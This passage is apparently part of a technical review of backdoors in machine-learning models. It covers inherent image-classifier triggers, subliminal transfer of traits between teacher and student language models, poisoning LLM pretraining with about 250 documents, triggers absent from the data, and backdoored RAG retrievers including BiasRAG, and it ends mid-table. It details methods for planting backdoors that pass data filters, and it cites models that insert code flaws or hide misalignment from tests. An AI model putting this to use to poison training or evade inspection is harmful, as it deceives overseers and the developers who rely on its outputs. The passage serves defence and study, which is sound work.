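An attacker need not interfere with training if the finished model already has a suitable weakness. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched for such weaknesses in 54 models downloaded from trusted sources. The attacker they assume has a copy of the model and a few sample inputs, and changes only the test inputs.

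Forty of the models classified images. Twenty of these were trained on ImageNet and came from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The other 20 were trained on CIFAR-10. The remaining 14 models were language models.

The team sorted 20 known backdoor attacks by the kind of change they make to an input, then used these kinds of change as templates. For a patch attack, for instance, they looked for a patch that would make an untouched model give a chosen label. If $f$ is the model, $g_\phi$ is a trigger with adjustable settings $\phi$, and $y_t$ is the target label, the search looks for

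$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_\phi(x)),\, y_t\big)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term falls as more of the altered inputs get the target label. The second is a penalty that rises steeply when the alteration becomes too large. The team counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type.

They found 315 "inherent backdoors", with at least one in every model. On an unmodified VGG16 from the PyTorch website, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels made the network give the target label to 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted patch in a poisoned ImageNet model. Similarly, adding the single word "tomatoes" made one film-review classifier wrong on 90% of the test reviews. The classifier plausibly learned that association from the name of the review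 site Rotten Tomatoes.

Success varied with the type of trigger. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the highest success rate found for each model averaged 88% for patches, 80% for reflections and 68% for colour filters. WaNet's warping reached only 31.5%, and Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models don't have this weakness because such distortions don't occur in the real world. "Composite" triggers, which replace half of the picture with part of a picture from another class, succeeded almost every time. I would give those cases little weight, because "airplane" is hardly a wrong answer when half of the picture shows an airplane.

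The team attributes the weaknesses mainly to the training data. They built triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. They also trained three networks on different random selections of 80% of the data, and triggers from one worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. This second test is less informative than it looks, because any two of these selections share about four-fifths of their pictures.

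Other results suggest that some of these weaknesses come from the dataset, through what its classes look like, and others from the peculiarities of one kind of network. Triggers found on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, rarely worked on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. One trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80% of the time there and 72% of the time on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger looked like parts of the target class, whereas ResNet-50's looked like random pixels.

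Defences designed for planted backdoors mostly failed against these triggers. On 16 of the 20 ImageNet models, STRIP let through at least 20% of the pictures carrying patches that worked on any class. Tao and colleagues suggest that STRIP relies on a trigger being foreign to the model's normal features, which an inherent trigger is not. Retraining a model on triggers generated during the training worked better. On one CIFAR-10 network, it cut the patch attack's success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. The same retraining cut the colour-filter attack's success rate only from 48% to 36% and had no effect on composite triggers.

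### Triggers from dataset statistics alone

Tao and colleagues needed access to a model to find its triggers, but *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) derives triggers from ImageNet's statistics without optimising against any model. The attacker changes nothing in training and needs only a copy of the data and the ability to alter test images.

They look for "directions" that lead towards a label. An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a direction is a list of $n$ changes to those values. In the simplest version of the idea, someone could average all the pictures labelled "goldfish", subtract the average of the others, and add a little of the difference to a new picture $x$:

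$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,(\mu_{\text{goldfish}} - \mu_{\text{others}})$$

If goldfish pictures tend to be more orange in the middle, $x'$ will be too. A network that has learned to associate this tint with goldfish may then be more likely to predict that label, even if the picture shows a bus.

This kind of search produces many coincidences. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so testing 100 candidate patterns against every label takes 100,000 comparisons. If a meaningless link passes the test once in a thousand tries, about 100 will pass. Mandal and colleagues write in their abstract that they used statistical controls to remove random correlations, but they don't name the controls there. A common control is to shuffle the labels among the pictures and repeat the search. Any link in the shuffled data is a coincidence, so a genuine link should be stronger than almost all the links found there.

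A genuine correlation in the data still might not affect a network, so the team also tested the patterns on trained models. The patterns pushed predictions towards particular labels more selectively than generic corruptions did. This comparison is needed because almost any damage to a picture changes some predictions. The patterns also worked across architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. Tao and colleagues' ResNet-50 triggers mostly failed to transfer to other architectures, perhaps because a trigger optimised against one network reflects that network's peculiarities as well as those of the data.

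The strength of the effect is less clear. The abstract says that the signals "directly and predictably alter model predictions", which could mean a new top answer or only a small rise in the target label's rank. A summary of Mandal and colleagues' paper on the document-sharing site DocShare describes more false positives and a higher rank for the target label "rather than consistent top-1 takeover". This is the site's wording, so it is weaker evidence than a published success rate. If it is accurate, the patterns usually raise the target label's rank without making it the model's answer. Their attack success rate would then be low, because that measure counts only the final answer, and they would be much weaker than Tao and colleagues' patches. A higher rank could still matter in a system that shows its five best guesses or acts whenever a label's score passes a threshold.

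### Whether an unplanted weakness is a backdoor

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by how the model behaves. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the same trigger must produce the attacker's label on most inputs, and a person must still classify the altered input as before. The definition applies whether an attacker planted the weakness or the model learned it by accident. They compare this to software, where a vulnerability is dangerous whether a criminal inserted it or a programmer made a mistake.

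Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give another reason to ignore a trigger's origin, which is that the data may not reveal it. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model's predictions towards "cat". But they found that adding a tennis ball could make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and they cite a similar result for deer antlers in CIFAR-10. They argue that without further assumptions the line between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial".

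The tennis ball is a weaker example than the hat, however, because a hat has nothing to do with being a cat. A tennis ball is what the label "tennis ball" means, and antlers are evidence of a deer. The model has to give one label to a picture that contains two things, and it picks the one the attacker added.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the word "backdoor" even more broadly. Their attacker can only send images to a finished classifier and read its outputs. A search program looks for alterations that make the outputs differ between two groups of images, and a wrapper program then uses those differences to sort new images. They report turning a classifier for sexual and other unsuitable content into one that sorts faces by demographic group. The attacker exploits a social bias to extract information, without making the classifier give a chosen wrong output.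 Cerreta and Costa say they "activate" a backdoor instead of installing one, but acknowledge that most work on backdoors assumes installation.

That assumption is the main argument for a narrower definition. An unplanted weakness lacks the training step that Goldblum and colleagues treat as part of a backdoor attack. Researchers also already call a single pattern that fools a model on many inputs a universal adversarial perturbation. Tao and colleagues reply that such perturbations have no target label and allow only tightly limited changes to the input. The claim about target labels is doubtful, since one of the two papers they cite for the term has "double targeted" in its title.

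Software security engineers call any exploitable flaw a vulnerability and usually reserve "backdoor" for a way in that somebody built deliberately. By that usage, the 315 flaws that Tao and colleagues found are vulnerabilities rather than backdoors.

The broad definition also makes "backdoor" a less useful term. All 54 models that Tao and colleagues studied had at least one inherent backdoor, so a customer who asks whether a model has a backdoor would always get the answer yes. They also cite earlier work in which such weaknesses caused scanners to report clean models as poisoned. After an alarm, the developer needs to know whether somebody planted the rule. If so, the developer can look for the poisoned examples, remove them and stop using the supplier. Otherwise, there is often nothing to delete, and the developer has to collect more varied data or retrain the model to resist the trigger.

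I find the narrower usage clearer, provided that safety tests cover both kinds of weakness. The term "natural backdoor" already has two meanings. Wenger and colleagues use it for a planted rule with an everyday object as its trigger, while Khaddaj and colleagues use it for a rule that nobody planted, as did an earlier version of the Purdue study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). Tao and colleagues' later term, "inherent backdoor", at least avoids that confusion, and Mandal and colleagues' "backdoor-like" doesn't imply that anyone was responsible.

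## Statistical patterns in language-model training text

Counting how often a feature occurs with each label can expose a planted word or a group of mislabelled photographs, but the text that trains a language model has no class labels. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

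In effect, every token $w_t$ is the label for the tokens before it. A defender could still calculate a z-score for each pairing of an earlier token with a later one, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairings. If one in a million were meaningless but scored high by chance, 10,000 would do so. Genuine associations would produce far more high scores, because "Burkina" nearly always comes before "Faso" and legal notices repeat the same phrases.

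The payload is also hard to count. Refusing a request or switching to French is a property of a whole reply, and no single token stands for it. If the data consist of prompts and replies, a defender can get round this by running a classifier that labels each reply, for instance as a refusal or an answer. Word counts then work as before. As an illustration, suppose that 250 of 100,000 prompts contain a trigger word, that the replies to those 250 are refusals, and that no other reply is. The z-score for the trigger word is

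$$z = \frac{1-0.0025}{\sqrt{0.0025 \times 0.9975/250}} \approx 316$$

A score like that would be obvious, but only a defender who thought to label refusals would calculate it. One who sorted the replies by language would see nothing unusual.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

Labelling replies doesn't help if the text contains nothing related to the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student model on lists of numbers from a teacher model, and the student acquired the teacher's animal preferences.

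The teacher is an ordinary language model. In its system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, the researchers tell it that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. The student starts as another copy of the same base model, without the owl instruction, and trains only on the teacher's sequences. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

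A filter removes anything that might mention the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed the original procedure and discarded every reply that was badly formatted or contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, so the remaining data had no words to count.

*Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026. According to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a news-agency report on that version, the team used GPT-4.1, and the student whose teacher preferred owls named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. The team saw clear increases across ten animals and trees. Students of badly behaved teachers also encouraged crime and violence, even after the team had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such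 as 666.

The teacher and the student generally need to share a base model. Training on a GPT-4.1 teacher's numbers did not give a Qwen model the love of owls, for example. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same limit when they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. The best Qwen students' letter-counting scores rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Nemotron student, from another model family, scored 9.5%, about the same as before, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

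### Why the shared base model matters

A short calculation shows why two copies of one model can pass on a trait in this way. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both start with, and let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that gives the teacher its trait. On the number prompts, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter at $\theta_0$. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

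$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap is never negative, and it is positive whenever the trait affects the number outputs. Suppose a model has two parameters and one output, with $J = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta_T = (3, 1)$. The teacher's output shifts by 5, so the student's step is proportional to (5, 10). This step differs in direction from the teacher's but has a positive component along the teacher's step. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small step down the gradient of some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too. A student from another base model has a different $J$, and its parameters have different functions, so the argument gives no reason to expect transfer.

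The guarantee covers only a first step from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to a whole training run, in which the student takes many steps and the teacher may have moved far from the start.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps by repeating an experiment from the original study on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits using ten of its 13 outputs. The student was trained only to match the teacher's other three outputs, which had no connection to any digit, on images of random noise. It still classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. The student's gradient and the gradient for digit recognition were almost unrelated, with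 an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from the student's updates, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. The effect therefore seems to come from many small overlaps adding up during training, at least in this network. A proposed countermeasure that keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early in training lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

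In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student in a fairly simple form. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Training on the numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar vector. They tested 16 animals. For four of them, the vector could not make the base model favour the animal, and students did not pick up the preference either.

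The effect may depend heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA fine-tunes a model by learning a small update to add to the original weights, which stay fixed. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning first grew and then shrank as they enlarged this update, and that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to know whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on a similar method. The digit network shows a related effect without LoRA, but its student had access to the teacher's exact outputs, which contain much more information than a list of sampled numbers.

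### Hidden traits that depend on a trigger

An acquired trait is a backdoor only if it depends on a trigger. A student model that answers "owl" whenever someone asks about animals has an unwanted preference that anyone can discover by asking.

Nief and colleagues found an effect much closer to a backdoor. They trained student copies of Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and every training example included a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. The system prompt worked as a trigger, although no attacker had chosen it and the teacher's preference for wolves did not depend on it.

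Dubiński and colleagues deliberately trained a trigger into Qwen3.5-9B teachers, which learned to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained students on about 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the prompts with male names or no name. They learned the rule only in part, since the teachers' rate for female names was 95.5%. Individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The trigger also worked for female names that the teachers had not trained on, where the students' rate was 20.2%.

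These students had a large advantage because they matched the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as seeing its text. Suppose a trait raises the teacher's probability of writing a 7 at some point from 30% to 31%. The probabilities show this shift directly. In sampled text, the standard error of a 30% share over $n$ samples is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/n}$, so the error shrinks to the size of the one-point shift only after about 2,100 samples. When Dubiński and colleagues used only sampled text, a student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

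A study of a different backdoor found the same divide. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which they did at least 99% of the time. The students then learned from number sequences or from replies to Dolly, a public set of instructions. With the most successful trigger, the students refused these percentages of triggered requests:

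| Student | Numbers, text only | Dolly, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 56.5 |

The untrained students refused at most 1.5% of the time, so the text alone passed on almost nothing. The high rates in the last column come from a trigger made of words common in the Dolly data, as in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. The distillation text therefore contained pieces of the trigger, and the teacher may have given refusal a slightly higher probability whenever one appeared. A variance backdoor transfers through ordinary high-contrast photographs in a similar way.

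Subliminal backdoors are therefore possible but difficult to plant. The attacker has to control a teacher with the same base model as the victim's, and the victim has to train on a great deal of its output. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that even demonstrations with simple traits usually take tens of thousands of examples. Developers who distil one of their own models into another would meet these conditions most easily, since they have access to the teacher's output probabilities and the two models often share a base.

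### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Planting a backdoor takes far less text when the documents contain the trigger and the payload openly. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage.

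They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then gibberish. The payload was harmless, since a successfully poisoned model only writes gibberish after the trigger. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes with half and twice as much clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

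The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models.

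Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. The team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly at all on the poisoning rate, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to a backdoor that switched off refusals. Results for GPT-3.5-turbo were similar.

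A likely reason is that clean text seldom contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the rule. More clean text lowers the poisoning rate without adding counterexamples. If this is right, the finding should not extend to common words, because a small, fixed number of documents can create a new association much more easily than it can change an existing one. For example, if a word appears in a million clean documents, 250 poisoned ones would make up only about 0.025% of the documents containing it. In a corpus ten times as large, that share would fall to about 0.0025%.

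The study leaves some doubt about the practical danger. The largest model it tested had 13 billion parameters, and the payloads were simple. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training run survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

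### What a fixed count does to frequency tests

A test that looks for features making up an unusual share of the corpus gets weaker as the corpus grows. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so a trigger that occurs once in each of 250 documents appears about once per billion tokens. Many surnames, misspellings and product codes must be equally rare.

Reading a random sample is also unlikely to reveal the poisoned documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, then the corpus has 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

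Adding clean text doesn't weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish that follows it. All 250 documents with the trigger turn into gibberish, however large the corpus is. If a defender labelled every document by whether it contained gibberish, and 1% of ordinary documents did, the trigger's z-score would be about 157. A larger corpus contains more strings to test, so the threshold for flagging a string has to rise, but it rises slowly. A normally distributed score exceeds 6 by chance about once in a billion tries and 7 about once in a trillion.

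The main obstacle, as in the example with refusals, is choosing what to label. Gibberish is easy to label because a program can find it without knowing the trigger. A payload of slightly slanted opinions or subtly faulty code would be much harder to label reliably, and a search for gibberish would miss it.

### Triggers that never appear in the data

Even the right labels help a defender only if the trigger is in the data. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors whose triggers are absent from the training data. The model learns a rule from examples of a broader pattern and applies it to a trigger that never appeared with the behaviour in training.

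As a harmless example, suppose that a training set contains replies in French to prompts that mention Paris, in Italian to prompts that mention Rome and in Spanish to prompts that mention Madrid. A model may learn to reply in the language of whichever capital the prompt mentions. It might then answer in German when a prompt mentions Berlin, even if no training example contains Berlin or a word of German. The z-score for "Berlin" is undefined because the count $f[w]$ is zero. A defender could still find high scores for Paris, Rome and Madrid, but would have to guess the rule that connects them and which new inputs it covers. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) list this kind of generalisation and subliminal learning as cases in which a dataset's effect may not be visible in its individual examples.

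Some triggers generalise much further than others. A mild case is Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking teachers, which were trained on 226 prompts with female names and answered in French on 95.1% of prompts with female names absent from the training data. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) tested a model that inserts security flaws into code when the prompt suggests it is working among other AI agents. After training on a broad range of such clues, the model was tested on five kinds of clue missing from its training data. It inserted flaws 97.6% of the time according to one automatic check and 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrow range reached only 18.5%. The broad training set was also larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

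Other triggers stay narrow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a citation of a numbered section in an internet standard as its trigger. The initial hypothesis was that the model would respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 phrases showed a narrower rule. Similar-looking strings also rarely set off the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia. It seems reasonable to expect wider generalisation when the training examples vary and share an obvious theme, but these experiments differ too much from one another to establish this.

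Souly and colleagues also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), in whose work models learned responses to particular prompts even though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training text. They reasonably conclude that filtering the data cannot by itself rule out a backdoor.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning could survive all 11 data-level defences they tested, and that even knowing exactly how the poison entered the dataset was not enough to filter it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing harmful training data with harmless data can hide bad behaviour without removing it. The resulting models passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when prompts contained cues from the harmful data.

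### Inspecting the trained model

Because the data may look clean, Draganov and colleagues recommend checking the model as well. Fine-tuned models are the easiest to check, since a defender can examine what the fine-tuning changed.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from the fine-tuned weights. The researchers settled every detail of the method before trying it on new trigger designs and two new model architectures, which makes the results more convincing than if they had adjusted it along the way. In all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors, the method ranked the correct trigger token first. It did less well against backdoors designed to evade it. In tests on SmolLM2, four kinds of evasion each defeated it on the same two fine-tuned models, whose trigger was "Pelican dossier". Even then it returned "hawk" or "folder", which would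 give an investigator a useful hint.

Similar methods can recover subliminal traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies them without the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA update with directions that represent words in the base model. The paper also cites a method that recovers a teacher's trait from the data by optimising a prompt. The number sequences therefore contain evidence of the trait, but a model is needed to detect it.

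Inspection can also lead to a partial repair. Blank and colleagues replaced the component of the student's activations along its learned vector with the base model's, which removed more than half of the trait. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA update at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, the preference for cats or eagles largely disappeared. This also showed where the accidental trigger was.

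These methods need access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model usually lack, and most of them need a trustworthy version of the model from before the fine-tuning. No such version exists for a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted in the main training run, because the model learned the trigger at the same time as everything else.

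## Bias planted in the retriever

In a RAG system, the language model answers partly from documents that another model, the retriever, finds. A backdoor in the retriever can therefore change the answers without altering the language model. Two research teams have planted such a backdoor by poisoning the retriever's training. In the first attack, the trigger is bad grammar, which ordinary users produce by accident. In the second, the trigger is a token or phrase that the attacker chooses, and the payload is a social bias.

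### How a query encoder learns what is relevant

Besides a query encoder for the questions, a retriever of this kind has a passage encoder, which turns every passage in the retrieval corpus into a vector. Both teams used Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a common design from 2020, which scores a passage $p$ for a question $q$ by the inner product of their vectors:

$$s(q,p) = E_q(q)^\top E_p(p)$$

The system returns the passages with the highest scores. Suppose a question has the vector (2, 1) and two passages have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives scores of 6 and 4, so the first passage ranks higher. If a small change in wording changed the question's vector to (1, 2), the scores would be 3 and 8, and the second passage would rank higher, although neither passage has changed.

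Developers train the encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question they also supply negatives, which are passages that don't answer it. If $p^+$ is the right passage and $N$ is the set of negatives, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{p^- \in N} e^{s(q,p^-)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. The loss falls as the right passage's score rises above those of the negatives. As with a classifier, the formula has no term for why two texts match. If an irrelevant feature tends to occur in both a question and its answer passage but not in the negatives, the encoders can lower the loss by placing texts with that feature close together.

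Retrievers also pick up irrelevant preferences without any attacker. Controlled experiments in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) showed that retrievers such as Dragon+ and Contriever favour shorter documents, and that such biases can outweigh factual evidence.

### Grammatical errors as a trigger

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) deliberately planted an irrelevant feature, grammatical errors, in 20% of the training pairs, affecting both the question and the passage that answers it. The errors were of 27 types and followed the pattern of mistakes in essays by learners of English. Every question kept its correct passage, so this was a clean-label attack. The team then put errors into 10,000 of the roughly 21 million Wikipedia passages in the corpus (0.048%) and treated those as the attacker's documents. In a later title for the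 paper, they call such triggers "public and unintentional", because anyone can activate the backdoor and most people who do will do so by accident.

The encoders learn this rule because it lowers the training loss, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a batch has 128 training pairs, a fifth of them with errors, and each question's negatives are the other 127 passages. When a question has errors, so do its own passage and about 25 of the negatives. An encoder that detected only errors could narrow 128 candidates to about 26, lowering the loss from $\ln 128 \approx 4.9$ to $\ln 26 \approx 3.3$. Many developers also use hard negatives, passages a keyword search finds because they share words with the question. These come mostly from clean text. If all the negatives were hard ones without errors, the errors alone would identify the right passage, and the loss could fall almost to zero.

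The experiments fit this account. On WebQuestions, a set of questions from Google's suggestions, Long and colleagues measured how often at least one of the attacker's passages was among the top five results for an ungrammatical question. The rate was 3.5% when all the negatives came from the same batch, 59.9% when all were hard negatives, and 12.5% with a mixture of the two. In a smaller mixture, removing the poisoned passages from the negatives raised the rate from 10.3% to 50.1%. Ungrammatical negatives evidently push ungrammatical texts apart, which weakens the backdoor. The retriever trained on hard negatives alone also returned the attacker's passages for 14.5% of correctly written questions, so its users would be more likely to notice the attack.

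The following are the top-five results, in per cent, on five question sets with the standard mixture of negatives. Accuracy is the share of correctly written questions for which the top five passages included a right one.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unpoisoned retriever | Accuracy, backdoored retriever | Attack success, correct questions | Attack success, questions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5 | 67.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
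| WebQuestions | 59.5 | 59.7 | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9 | 68.9 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 70.5 | 71.1 | 0.8 | 41.9 |
| SQuAD | 33.5 | 34.1 | 1.5 | 52.2 |

Testing the retriever on correctly written questions reveals very little about the backdoor. Accuracy on them barely changed, and on the first three datasets the backdoored retriever returned one of the attacker's passages not much more often than the roughly 0.24% expected from drawing five passages at random from the corpus.

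These tests lack an important control, the unpoisoned DPR retriever on questions with errors. Some of the matches might occur without poisoning, because two badly written texts have something in common. A separate experiment on Contriever includes this comparison. With ungrammatical questions, the attacker's passages reached the top five 1.6% of the time on the clean version and 8.9% on the backdoored one. The poisoning therefore had an effect there, but errors alone accounted for part of the rate. The accuracy figures for DPR lack the same control. On Natural Questions, the backdoored DPR retriever's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 47.9% when the questions contained errors, and it isn't clear how much a clean retriever's accuracy would also have fallen.

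The attack also required inserting 10,000 passages, which is a lot of text despite being a small share of the corpus, and it counted as a success if any one of them appeared in the results. An attacker with a single message would need many versions of it. But the inserted passages need not resemble the rest of the corpus. In a smaller corpus of 210,000 passages, 100 film reviews with errors reached the top 25 for 14.5% of ungrammatical questions, compared with 11.8% for 100 Wikipedia passages.

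When Long and colleagues planted one kind of error at a time, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time with either wrong verb forms or substituted synonyms, but only 2% of the time with wrong prepositions.

Because the errors come from learners' essays, people who write English as a second language might activate this backdoor more often than native speakers. They would then receive more of the attacker's passages, even if the attacker did not mean to target them. Long and colleagues cite 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails but found no precise data for search queries, so it is hard to estimate how often this would happen.

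### Filters and paraphrasing

Long and colleagues first tried to filter the attacker's passages out of the corpus by using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure how probable each passage was. This clearly identified passages from an earlier attack, which an algorithm had optimised into unnatural text, but not passages with a few grammatical errors. Filtering by the length of each passage's vector also failed.

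Rewriting the questions worked much better. When the team asked ChatGPT to paraphrase the ungrammatical questions, the attack's top-five success rate on the smaller corpus fell from 6.6% to 0.1%, about the same as for grammatical questions. They consider this defence impractical because developers would have to anticipate the attack and paraphrasing can change a question's meaning. The first objection is weak because the instruction to ChatGPT didn't mention grammar, so a developer could use it without knowing the trigger. The second is fair, and the team didn't report how often the retriever still found the right passage for the paraphrased questions.

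A developer with access to the training pairs could also count errors. The following numbers are an illustration, not an experimental result. Natural Questions has about 58,900 training pairs. Suppose that a grammar checker flags both texts in the poisoned 20%, and that elsewhere it flags 5% of questions and 5% of passages independently. It would then flag 24% of all passages, but 84% of the passages whose questions it also flags. Those questions number about 14,100, so the z-score is

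$$z = \frac{0.84-0.24}{\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76/14{,}100}} \approx 167$$

This test compares two features of a pair, whereas the earlier tests on words compared a feature with a label. Errors in questions are common and aren't evidence of an attack by themselves, but there is little reason for them to occur together with errors in the passages that answer those questions. The test requires the training pairs, so someone who downloads only the finished encoder can't run it.

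### BiasRAG and its three training aims

Long and colleagues' backdoor retrieves whatever the attacker has put in the corpus. BiasRAG, an attack Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Your RAG is Unfair*, has a narrower purpose. It uses a backdoored query encoder to make a RAG system's answers worse for one group of people. The trigger is a short, meaningless token in the question. For systems that strip out such tokens, they propose using an ordinary phrase.

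In the first phase, the attacker trains the query encoder before the victim downloads it. The passage encoder stays unchanged, because developers seldom want to recalculate the vectors for a whole corpus, so the attack moves only the questions. The training has three aims:

- A question about the target group that contains the trigger should move towards words that express the chosen bias.
- A question about any other group should stay close to its proper answer passage, even with the trigger.
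- A question about the target group without the trigger should stay close to its answer passage and away from the biased words.

The encoder therefore has to learn to associate biased words with the combination of trigger and group. With the first aim alone, it might associate the trigger with biased words regardless of the group, or associate the group with biased words even when the trigger is absent. An ordinary fairness test could catch the second mistake.

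In the second phase, the attacker adds fluent documents to the victim's retrieval corpus that are broadly relevant to the target group and slanted the way the attacker wants. When the trigger shifts the question's vector, the system is more likely to retrieve these documents, and the language model draws on their wording in its answer.

Bagwe and colleagues tested BiasRAG with DPR as the retriever and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the main language model. One task was to complete text from BOLD, a set of prompts for measuring social bias, and the other was to answer questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. They compared it with PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds documents, and TrojanRAG, an attack that plants a backdoor in the retrieval step, after adapting both to produce social bias. The success rates, in per cent, were:

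| Task | Attack | Target group with trigger | Other groups with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | PoisonedRAG | 13.84 | 43.41 |
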